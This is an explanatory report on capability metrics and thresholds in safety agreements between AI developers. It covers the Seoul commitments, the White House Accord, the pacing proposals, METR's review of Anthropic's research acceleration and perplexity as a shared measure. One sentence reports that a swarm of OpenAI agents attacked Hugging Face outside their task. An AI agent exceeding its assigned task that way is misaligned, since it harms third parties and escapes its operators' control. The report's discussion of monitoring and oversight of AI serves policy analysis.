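# Agreed safety metrics and disputed evaluations in agreements between AI developers

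## Agreements between AI developers and the measures they lack

A handful of companies build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. Since 2023 they have made a series of voluntary safety promises, and in autumn 2026 the heads of two of these companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, went further and called for common limits on how fast or how far the models advance. Such a limit needs a measure that every party takes in the same way. Developers do not yet have one, and as of early December 2026 they have adopted no common number at which they must stop or slow down. The agreements they have signed, chiefly the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 and the White House Accord of September 2026, commit each company to controlling and testing its own models. A shared capability threshold, a compulsory waiting period between model generations and an industry standards body were all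 still proposals at the last report.

### What a metric does in an agreement

Suppose two developers promise each other that neither will release a model able to break into well-defended computer networks until its safeguards are ready. Both can keep this promise in good faith and still behave quite differently, because neither knows what the other means by "able" or "well-defended". So they write down a procedure. They build 100 practice networks, give every model the same tools and eight hours on each network, and count the networks it breaks into. The count, together with the procedure for obtaining it, is a metric. They also set a threshold, the value at which the agreement requires some action. If a model breaks into 50 or more networks, its developer can't release it until an outside team has approved the safeguards. Running a model through the networks is an evaluation, a word that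 also covers looser studies of what a model can do or tends to do.

With an agreed metric, each developer knows what it has promised and when the duty begins, and it can judge from a rival's score whether the rival is complying. Checking compliance matters most between competitors, because a company that holds back a product wants to know that the others would do the same.

Chance alone can still produce a wrong answer. If the networks are equally hard and the attempts independent, a model that would succeed on 55 percent of such networks in the long run will score below 50 in about one evaluation in seven, and the parties will miss that it crossed the threshold. A model with a long-run rate of 45 percent will score 50 or more in nearly one evaluation in five, which is a false alarm. If the parties agreed to treat any score of 45 or more as a crossing, they would miss the stronger model only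 about 2 percent of the time, but more than half of the weaker model's evaluations would produce false alarms.

A longer test would reduce both errors but cost more, and no choice of cut-off eliminates both. A false alarm costs the developer weeks of sales, while much of the harm from a miss falls on outsiders. Two companies that agree on the metric and on every score may therefore still disagree about what a score of 48 obliges them to do.

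### The commitments of 2024

The first sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which severe risks from a model would become intolerable unless reduced. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

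The signatories accepted that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but each company could define its own threshold in terms of capabilities, estimated risk, safeguards or the setting in which people would use the model. A company could therefore honour the commitments in full with a threshold that no other company used. Outsiders could ask whether a developer had followed its own framework, but they had no common scale for judging whether two developers had stopped at the same point.

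The industry already had an organization that could develop such a scale. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to develop and share good safety practices, including for evaluations. The Forum issues guidance, but members have not used the Forum to set a binding limit on one another.

### September 2026: a call for pacing and a plan for a standards body

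The current round of proposals began on 12 September 2026, when *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. His second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although the attack was not part of their task.

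Amodei's plan had three steps:

1. Embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access much like an employee's, would work inside every frontier company and check that it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

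Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators immediately and unconditionally. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this a "great idea" and said his company would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The limits on the rate of progress remained a proposal. Amodei thought they would need government help because some forms of coordination are "legally challenging", but he urged companies to set voluntary standards together without waiting for legislation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

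Limiting the rate of AI progress requires a way to measure that progress. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, uses "pacing" to mean moderating the time at which developers build AIs "above a specified capability level". Someone has to specify that level, and others have to be able to tell when a model has reached it. ABC News reported that Amodei compared a speed limit on self-improving AI to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles. The comparison helps explain the politics, since both sides kept a deterrent under those treaties. But inspectors can count missiles, whereas they would have to infer a model's capability from its performance on tests.

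In the same weeks, AI developers were discussing an institution that might do this work. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, had proposed a US-backed standards body in July. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The name came out nine days later. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) without government oversight, and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. According to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), it is modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory body of the US securities industry.

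*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese summary of a report by The Information, gives the fullest description of what SAFA would do. SAFA would support outside testing before a model's release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, work out how companies should fulfil their existing voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. The planners had not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself, or how it would share the work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that already tests frontier models.

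They had not settled who would be covered either. Meta and many developers of open models were to stay outside the first round but could come under the standards later if their models reached the relevant capability level, which SAFA would determine using its own benchmarks. SAFA would therefore need an agreed capability metric to decide whom its rules apply to, and a company that wanted to stay out, or wanted a rival brought in, would have a reason to contest that metric from the start. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has already rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards. It also describes SAFA's name as provisional.

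At the end of September, SAFA was still a plan, and its leading posts were unfilled. Its status in December is unclear. Neither OpenAI's 30 November statement on shared standards nor CNA's report on the White House's meeting with the companies on 3 December mentions it.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is a commitment, but a voluntary one: as the National Law Review explains, it has no legal force and no penalties, and no federal agency supervises compliance. Its substance is four layers of control inside and around each company:

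- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment, with cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended hacking named as concerns;
- an internal team that tests whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who makes the same assessment from outside;
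- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

Trump's administration met the signatories again on 3 December, with SpaceX in place of xAI, and set dates for parts of the agreement. CNA reported that by 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for implementing its internal controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have the board committee meet on compliance by the same day.

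These deadlines are the most definite commitments that developers have jointly accepted, and anyone can check them. They require companies to have teams, auditors and committees in place by certain dates, but they don't set a maximum acceptable score. The signatories left out technical standards, testing methods and rules on who qualifies as an independent auditor, as the National Law Review points out. Two companies could meet every deadline with auditors who run different tests, under different conditions, against different internal standards. Even if both audits were honest and thorough, nobody could say which company had the more dangerous model.

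The signatories promised to meet regularly to establish standards, and this clause could in time produce a common metric. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) singles out the same clause as a possible antitrust problem. The law firm sees a precedent for the Accord in the voluntary commitments that the Biden administration obtained from a similar group of companies in July and September 2023. Three rounds of promises in just over three years show that the companies are willing to sign, but they have not yet agreed on a shared measurement.

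### Two proposals of 30 November 2026

On 30 November OpenAI and Amodei each published a proposal that depends on capability thresholds. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote the company's proposal as a post. Anews traces it to a 22 November essay in which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, asked developers to agree on measures of progress and on the improvements in monitoring they would need before passing each threshold.

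OpenAI proposed two principles. The first is that there should be limits on how far AI surpasses people, which can move as safety techniques and human abilities improve. The second is that a developer should show that its safeguards are sufficient before going beyond a capability threshold. As the metric, the company favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, "used alongside other evaluations". For the first threshold, it would judge safeguards by monitorability, meaning how well overseers can follow a model's reasoning and actions.

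This is the most specific proposal on what to measure, and OpenAI backed it by publishing its own perplexity results over time. But it did not give a value for the first threshold, say what happens when perplexity and the other evaluations conflict, or say who decides whether a developer has shown enough. Altman and Brockman conceded that interpreting shared standards will "inevitably require some degree of judgment".

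Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls for legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, compulsory testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and "pacing the frontier". According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, the last principle means that an agency would set capability thresholds with corresponding safety requirements, and could block the training or deployment of a model that reaches a threshold without meeting the requirements. The commentary adds that Amodei prefers such blocking to caps on computing power. The Japanese outlet Mynavi News gives a similar account in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Neither summary reports a metric for the thresholds.

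| | OpenAI's statement | Amodei's essay |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Standards shared by developers | Legislation |
| Metric | Perplexity, with other evaluations | None in the summaries by Mynavi News and Hot Air |
| Who sets the thresholds | Not specified | A government agency |
| Duty at a threshold | Show sufficient safeguards, beginning with monitorability | Meet the agency's safety and security requirements |
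| If the developer falls short | No sanction specified | The agency may block training or deployment |
| Value of the first threshold | None given | None in the summaries |

The two texts are partly complementary, since OpenAI offers a candidate metric and Amodei an authority that could act on it. They could also conflict, because an agency free to choose its own thresholds might well reject perplexity. Developers who had planned around perplexity would then have to satisfy two scales.

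Under Amodei's speed limit, a developer would have to wait, "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", before it used a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. The wait is easy to measure, but "significantly more capable" has no unit, so a developer that classed its new model as a modest improvement would not have to wait.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project raised a deeper objection the same day, which Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. They argued that regulators cannot decide model by model because nobody knows how to determine reliably what dangers a model may pose in future, and that official approval would then lend legitimacy to risky work. A threshold on general capability avoids part of this difficulty because it does not require a forecast of each danger, but it assumes that danger rises closely enough with measured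 capability for capability to serve as a proxy. If that assumption is wrong, both companies' proposals lose much of their value, even if everyone measures capability carefully.

The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that the softer requirements would bind anyone. He sees no way to specify a risk report that a determined company could not easily game. He also says that Anthropic already keeps one safety framework for compliance with California's AI law and another that it treats as the real one. A fixed metric would give companies less room to game the requirements, though they could still look for favourable test conditions.

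The field does have common numerical thresholds, but they determine which developers are covered, not the level of capability at which a developer has to stop. In the legislative framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June, the obligations would fall on developers who train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations (FLOP) and who also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, as The Decoder reported. A critic whom Hot Air quotes objects that today's frontier models take about 10<sup>27</sup> operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and that the California and New York laws use 10<sup>26</sup>. This dispute is about where to set the threshold and not about the unit, whereas a capability threshold would invite argument over both.

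Anthropic has meanwhile acted on its own. According to Mynavi News, it has moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January 2027 and will delay further if its safety and security work is not far enough along. It is also testing a shorter version of the waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that raises the frontier of performance, it will not use that model for research meant to make the next generation more capable. Since the trial is voluntary, Anthropic decides which models raise the frontier.

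## How two parties read the same evidence on research speed at Anthropic

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets a threshold for research acceleration, which is how much faster AI development proceeds than in an earlier reference period. As with its trial waiting period, Anthropic judges for itself whether it has crossed the threshold. In August 2026 the company said publicly that it had not. In November METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed the company's internal figures and thought it might have.

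The dispute covers both July and October, and an answer for October doesn't settle the question for July. METR asked whether the models that Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the threshold. It separately estimated how fast the company was improving its models in October, when Anthropic had stronger models that it had not released.

### The threshold

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the threshold from the version of the policy that took effect in July 2026. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, but she took no part in its investigation of Anthropic and wrote in a personal capacity. The policy calls the threshold "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". In her summary, Anthropic crosses it when two conditions hold:

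1. The company observes or expects overall capabilities to progress "twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI was contributing much" to AI research.
2. The doubling is "plausibly attributable to AI automating AI R&D", rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

The 80,000 Hours podcast transcript *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes this more simply as two years of progress in one. By the time it reaches that pace, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

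This threshold is more precise than most in AI safety frameworks because it includes a number. But the summary does not specify a unit for "capabilities", the dates of the reference period, or how sure the company must be that it has reached the number.

### METR's objection to the February report

Anthropic and METR had already disagreed once in 2026. Anthropic publishes periodic Risk Reports, and in February it argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR agreed that the risk was very low but objected to Anthropic's evidence.

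Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff about their use of the model. METR thought the sample too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor. Its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one. METR also objected that Anthropic had addressed full automation and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially long before it took the work over.

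METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the evidence in the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. The absence of public reports is fairly weak evidence, since the heaviest use of a model for AI research takes place inside the company that built it. Anthropic then shared planned changes to its text, but METR wrote in the updated version of its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that it still did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion.

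So a claim can be true even if the developer has failed to show it. An agreement between developers has to specify whether the claim must be true or the developer must show that it is. The choice matters more when the measured value is close to the threshold, as it was by the summer.

### The July models

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's products. Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low". A security writer's commentary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), found noticeably less conviction behind the rating than in February, because the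 company's best task-based tests had saturated, with models scoring too near the top for the tests to separate strong models from stronger ones.

In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its work significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two differed. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR worked through the private figures and found an acceleration of 1.97 on one leading indicator.

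Anthropic's central estimate of 1.97 was 1.5 percent below the threshold of 2, and nobody can measure research speed that precisely. Its public statement described that estimate accurately, and the company had a reason for favoring a lower figure. But readers could not tell from the statement how close the estimate was to the threshold, or that Anthropic could not rule out having crossed it. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

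In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". These judgments are compatible, since an early warning is only useful if it comes before the danger does. Oddly, METR's view differed little from Anthropic's private one, as both considered a crossing plausible. Anthropic told the public which side of the threshold its best estimate fell on, while METR reported that the true value could be on the other side.

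### The October estimate

Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks on the wider investigation, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They studied internal test scores, computing and staffing data, and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They published the results on 5 November as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Before publication, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative.

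Most of METR's team concluded that in October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3, and METR acknowledged that the team still disagreed considerably after seeing the internal evidence.

The main evidence open to outsiders is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. METR plotted each model's score against its date and estimated that the slope after October 2025 was 1.9 times the slope before. The forum post *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) gives the recent trend in METR's graph as 29 points a year. Dividing by 1.9 gives an earlier trend of about 15 points a year.

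Different choices of data and method produce quite different accelerations. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) report several of them:

| Data or method | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's published figure for Claude Haiku 5.5, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
| METR's main analysis, with those models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
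| METR's analysis with models from other developers included | 1.4 times |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's overall judgement, including the redacted evidence | about 2 times |

The 1.97 for July came from an indicator in the August report, and none of these numbers is a correction of it. The 1.9 is the average trend over a year that ended after Anthropic had trained two further models. If progress was still speeding up during that year, the rate was above the average in October and below it in the first months.

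### Why the estimate moves

Anthropic's threshold refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, while METR compared recent growth with a 19-month average. These two baseline rates could easily differ. METR warned that it may have overestimated the acceleration if Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. If the company's fastest sustained rate was 10 percent higher than METR's average, the estimated acceleration falls from 1.9 times to 1.7. But AI tools were already in use during part of the 19 months. If they raised the average by 10 percent, growth in October was 2.1 times what it would have been without them. These modest adjustments put the company on opposite sides of the threshold.

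The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent models that Anthropic had not released. The company finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August and September, and Model 4 in September and October. Their scores account for the rise from 1.7 to 1.9. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that they also change the shape of the trend. With only public models, one can argue that capability jumped once, when Anthropic's Mythos models arrived, and otherwise grew at its old pace. The unreleased models make that argument hard to defend.

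A mixture of the two remains possible. dprkay refitted METR's graph with a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier slope, and thought this matched the data quite well. This was one person's quick exercise, but it shows that a handful of points isn't enough to choose between these readings. A jump raises the average for the year in which it happens but is no evidence about the next year's rate, so someone who accepts this fit will put the current rate well below double the earlier one.

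Insiders and outsiders can also reach different conclusions because they see different data. A rival who saw only released models would probably have calculated a lower acceleration than METR did, and could have concluded in good faith that Anthropic was well below its threshold.

A capability index has no natural unit, so whoever builds it must decide how much harder one task is than another. If the scale puts more distance between the hardest tasks, recent models appear to have improved faster. According to Brinsa, the range from 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. The parties therefore can't use the data to choose among them. The narrower interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or scale, so it makes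 the result look more certain than it is.

Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, but it also changes the question, because Anthropic's threshold is about its own progress. A group of developers might prefer a scale fitted to all their models, which would make them less likely to find that any of them had crossed the threshold.

The index also favours tasks with answers that a program can check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that such benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. He cites internal OpenAI data in which the length of task that models complete with 80 percent success grew much more slowly between June and October than popular forecasts implied. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, so his argument bears on what the index means but can't show that Anthropic's research failed to speed up. METR saw possible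 errors in both directions, since growth in AECI has at times understated growth in real-world impact. Later in November, METR staff published an update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to its full title, those capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October, and that other causes played a large part in late 2025. 80,000 Hours outlines METR's reasoning, which is that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted. The details are redacted. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor,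 according to Brinsa.

AI's share of the increase matters because the threshold requires a doubling due to AI. If growth is 1.9 times the earlier rate, 80 percent of the 0.9 increase is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times. For AI alone to double the rate at the same share, total growth would have to reach 2.25 times the earlier rate. A reader who requires the whole doubling to come from AI will find the October estimate short, while one who requires only most of it to come from AI will find the estimate very close. The words "plausibly attributable" seem to favour the looser reading, though not decisively.

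It is also unclear whether "automating" includes assistance. Staff told METR that AI was mainly assisting human researchers, with only some early signs that autonomous contributions were becoming more important. If assistance doesn't count, even a tripling of research speed might not meet the second condition. But that reading would defeat the purpose of an early warning, since the danger comes from the speed of research, however humans and AI divide the work.

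Cotra tests the attribution another way, by asking how much AI would have to help each researcher to double overall progress. Capability grows through more training compute and better algorithms, and compute has kept growing at its old pace. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four, with compute still contributing one, algorithms must contribute three and so improve three times as fast. Cotra puts the figure at about 2.5 to 3 and widens it to 2 to 3 for uncertainty. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model where labour and experiments matter equally and output rises with the square root of each, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. She then allows for new ideas becoming harder to find and arrives at a roughly tenfold increase.

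In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that their best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. This is close to Cotra's estimate of ten, which is suggestive, but she says her number could be substantially higher or lower, and staff voted with emoji reactions. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, consistent with its criticism of the February survey.

### Anthropic's answer

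Anthropic's position shifted between August and November. In the week of METR's report, the company said in its share offering filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, according to Cotra. She read the same policy alongside METR's findings and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The disagreement may come partly from the policy's phrase "observes or expects". If the phrase covers expectations about the near future, a company that expected a doubling soon would meet the first condition before the doubling happened. If it covers only the present rate, the company could wait for better evidence.

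Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees the policy, replied to METR on the day of publication. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much". He did not say in it whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. He promised that in the coming weeks the company would publish its own analysis of how fast it was progressing, including where it stood against the policy.

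That analysis could narrow the dispute if it specifies the dates of the reference period, the version of the index and the share of the doubling that must come from AI. A new central estimate that leaves these unspecified would not narrow it.

### When to act on an uncertain crossing

Even if Anthropic and METR agreed on the probability that growth had at least doubled, the right response would still depend on how harmful a mistake in each direction would be.

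Let p be the probability of a crossing, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Acting is a mistake if there was no crossing, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Waiting is a mistake if there was one, so its expected cost is p × M. Acting is the better choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which is the same as

p > F / (F + M).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, a party should act when a crossing is more likely than not. If a miss is three times as bad, the party should act when the probability of a crossing is above 25 percent.

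METR's published interval can only illustrate the rule, because METR did not publish a probability that growth exceeded 2. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm follows a bell curve, is a common choice for a ratio such as the acceleration. Under that assumption, an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.16 in the logarithm. The middle of the interval on the logarithmic scale is about 2.05, a little above METR's estimate of 1.9, and either value is a reasonable centre for the curve.

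| Centre of the curve | Probability of more than 2 | If both mistakes cost the same | If a miss costs three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9, METR's estimate | 37% | Wait | Act |
| 2.05, middle of the interval | 56% | Act | Act |

Two analysts with the same published interval can thus reach opposite decisions because they chose different centres for it, a choice both would consider minor. They will disagree whenever a miss is between about 0.8 and 1.7 times as bad as a false alarm. Outside that range they would make the same decision. The parties may therefore gain more from discussing how bad each error would be than from refining the estimate.

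For Anthropic, a false alarm seems to do fairly little harm. If crossing the threshold requires better security and closer monitoring, a false alarm brings forward work that the company intends to do anyway. A miss would leave weaker protections on models that are speeding up their own development. On those assumptions, a miss does well over three times as much harm as a false alarm, and Anthropic should have acted on its private estimate in July. If an agreement required a developer to stop training, a false alarm would do far more harm, and the same evidence might justify waiting.

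The decision to act also depends on who bears the harm from each mistake. Suppose a miss harms society three times as much as a false alarm, but the developer bears all the harm from a false alarm and only a tenth of the harm from a miss. Society should act when the probability exceeds 25 percent, while a developer considering only its own losses would wait until it exceeded 77 percent. Both figures in the table, 37 and 56 percent, fall between these thresholds, so society should act on either figure and the developer would wait, even if no one distorted a measurement.

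### Prior beliefs and commercial interests

People also start from different expectations. Before seeing the internal evidence, METR's staff had reasons to doubt a large acceleration, because ideas yield diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on compute. thezvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Suppose one analyst starts with a belief centred on 1.3, with a 95 percent range from about 0.9 to 1.9, and another starts with a belief centred on 2 that is equally wide on the logarithmic scale. Both update on METR's estimate of 1.9, using the bell curve from before. The first ends with a probability of about 6 percent that growth has more than doubled, and the second with about 40 percent. If a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, the first should wait and the second should act. Both have reasoned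 correctly from the same data, and their conclusions would converge only with more data or an agreed starting belief.

METR's staff also updated on the redacted evidence, and most of them ended at about 2. A sceptic who has seen only the index can't make the same update. Mother Jones quotes one sceptic who wrote that the report "is missing too much". That is a sensible reaction to a conclusion that depends on evidence one can't see, but it doesn't show that the conclusion is wrong.

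Anthropic has commercial reasons to prefer either a low or a high figure. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reported that the company was preparing for what could be the largest share offering ever. A figure under 2 spares Anthropic new duties and awkward questions, while a figure over 2 would show investors that its technology is improving faster than before. The lawyers who draft securities filings also generally prefer to disclose a risk too early rather than too late. The change from "not yet" in August to "may imminently meet" in November could reflect new models, a change of mind or a different audience, and the public record doesn't show which. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi credits Anthropic with disclosing a good deal in the August document that it had no obligation to reveal, some of it alarming.

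METR has interests of its own. It takes donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Mother Jones mentions critics who doubt that METR can act as a check on Anthropic while it depends on the company's cooperation, which might lead it to soften its findings. Others may suspect METR of exaggerating, since the AI safety field is small and most of its members fear extreme risks. METR's staff contradicted Anthropic on the July threshold, which is some evidence that they did not soften their findings. They also moved away from what they had expected, which is some evidence against exaggeration.

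### Who has to prove it

When the evidence is this uncertain, the burden of proof can decide the outcome. An agreement might require the developer to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it is below the threshold. Or it might presume the developer is below the threshold until someone else shows, with the same confidence, that it has crossed it. Under the cost rule, the first version implies that a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and the second implies the reverse.

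If measurements are as precise as METR's index estimate, a developer could prove that it was below 2 only if its central estimate was about 1.5 or less. A challenger could prove that the developer had crossed 2 only if the estimate was about 2.6 or more. Between those values, whichever party has the burden of proof loses. METR's 1.9 for October is well inside that range, and so is the 1.97 for July, unless the July indicator was far more precise than the index.

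METR's reviews put the burden of proof on the developer, at least for the quality of the argument. In February, METR wanted Anthropic to demonstrate that the risk was very low, and it found the demonstration inadequate even though it believed the conclusion. By contrast, Anthropic's public statement in August treated the threshold as uncrossed as long as the best estimate stayed under 2. Cotra's summary of the policy doesn't clearly support either approach. Under that summary, AI's role need only be plausible, and there is no standard of proof for the doubling itself.

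The practical argument for putting the burden of proof on the developer is that it holds the data and can run more tests. But no one can yet measure a speed-up well enough to prove that it is below 2, so a strict version of this rule would treat nearly every fast-moving developer as having crossed the threshold. If the burden fell on a challenger instead, the challenger would need evidence that the developer controls, and the developer would gain from keeping the measurement vague. Parties could reduce both problems by lowering the standard of proof, or by adding duties in steps as the probability of a crossing rises, such as closer monitoring at 40 percent and a halt at 90 percent.

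## Perplexity as a measure common to all developers

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI asked developers, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, to compare their models by how well they predict text. He published several years of OpenAI's own results as a first step. This measure requires neither an invented scale nor an estimate of AI's share of the progress, which were two sources of the dispute between METR and Anthropic.

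### What log-perplexity measures

In pretraining, a language model is trained on a huge body of text to predict each token, which is a word or a piece of a word, from the tokens before it. The result is a base model. Pachocki's measure applies to the base model, before later training teaches it to follow instructions, reason at length and use tools.

To take the measurement, a tester needs text that the model did not see in training, known as held-out text. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The tester records the probability p that it gave to the token that actually follows, takes minus the natural logarithm of p, and averages over all N tokens:

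log-perplexity = (1/N) × the sum of −ln p(next token).

Researchers also call this average the cross-entropy loss, or just the loss. A model that was always certain and always right would score 0. Suppose a model gave the three tokens in a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The three terms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their mean is 0.77. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, as the formula in Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* shows. Here it is about 2.15, so the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between slightly more than two equally likely tokens.

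Perplexity also measures how much the model could compress the text. An encoder that uses the model's predictions can store a token of probability p in about −log<sub>2</sub> p bits, so less likely tokens take more bits. This is why Pachocki calls pretraining the training of a compressor.

### Pachocki's figures and the limit he proposes

OpenAI's test text is a fixed snapshot of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Weights & Biases, a maker of machine-learning tools, writes in a summary that OpenAI used its code this way for GPT-4.5. OpenAI kept the code out of the training data because public test questions, or close variants of them, had often appeared in models' training data.

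The table combines figures from Pachocki's essay with details from Multiplayer.it's *OpenAI propone dei limiti per l'IA*, which gives the value for GPT-5.6 Sol and names GPT-6.2 Astra as the model at 0.76. The third column converts each loss into the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gave to the correct token.

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Probability of the right token | Ability that OpenAI associates with it |
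|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0.83 | 44% | None named |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | about 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematics problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Unknown |

These small differences accumulate with each token. Over a 100-token passage, the 0.07 gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra means the newer model gives the actual text a probability about a thousand times higher.

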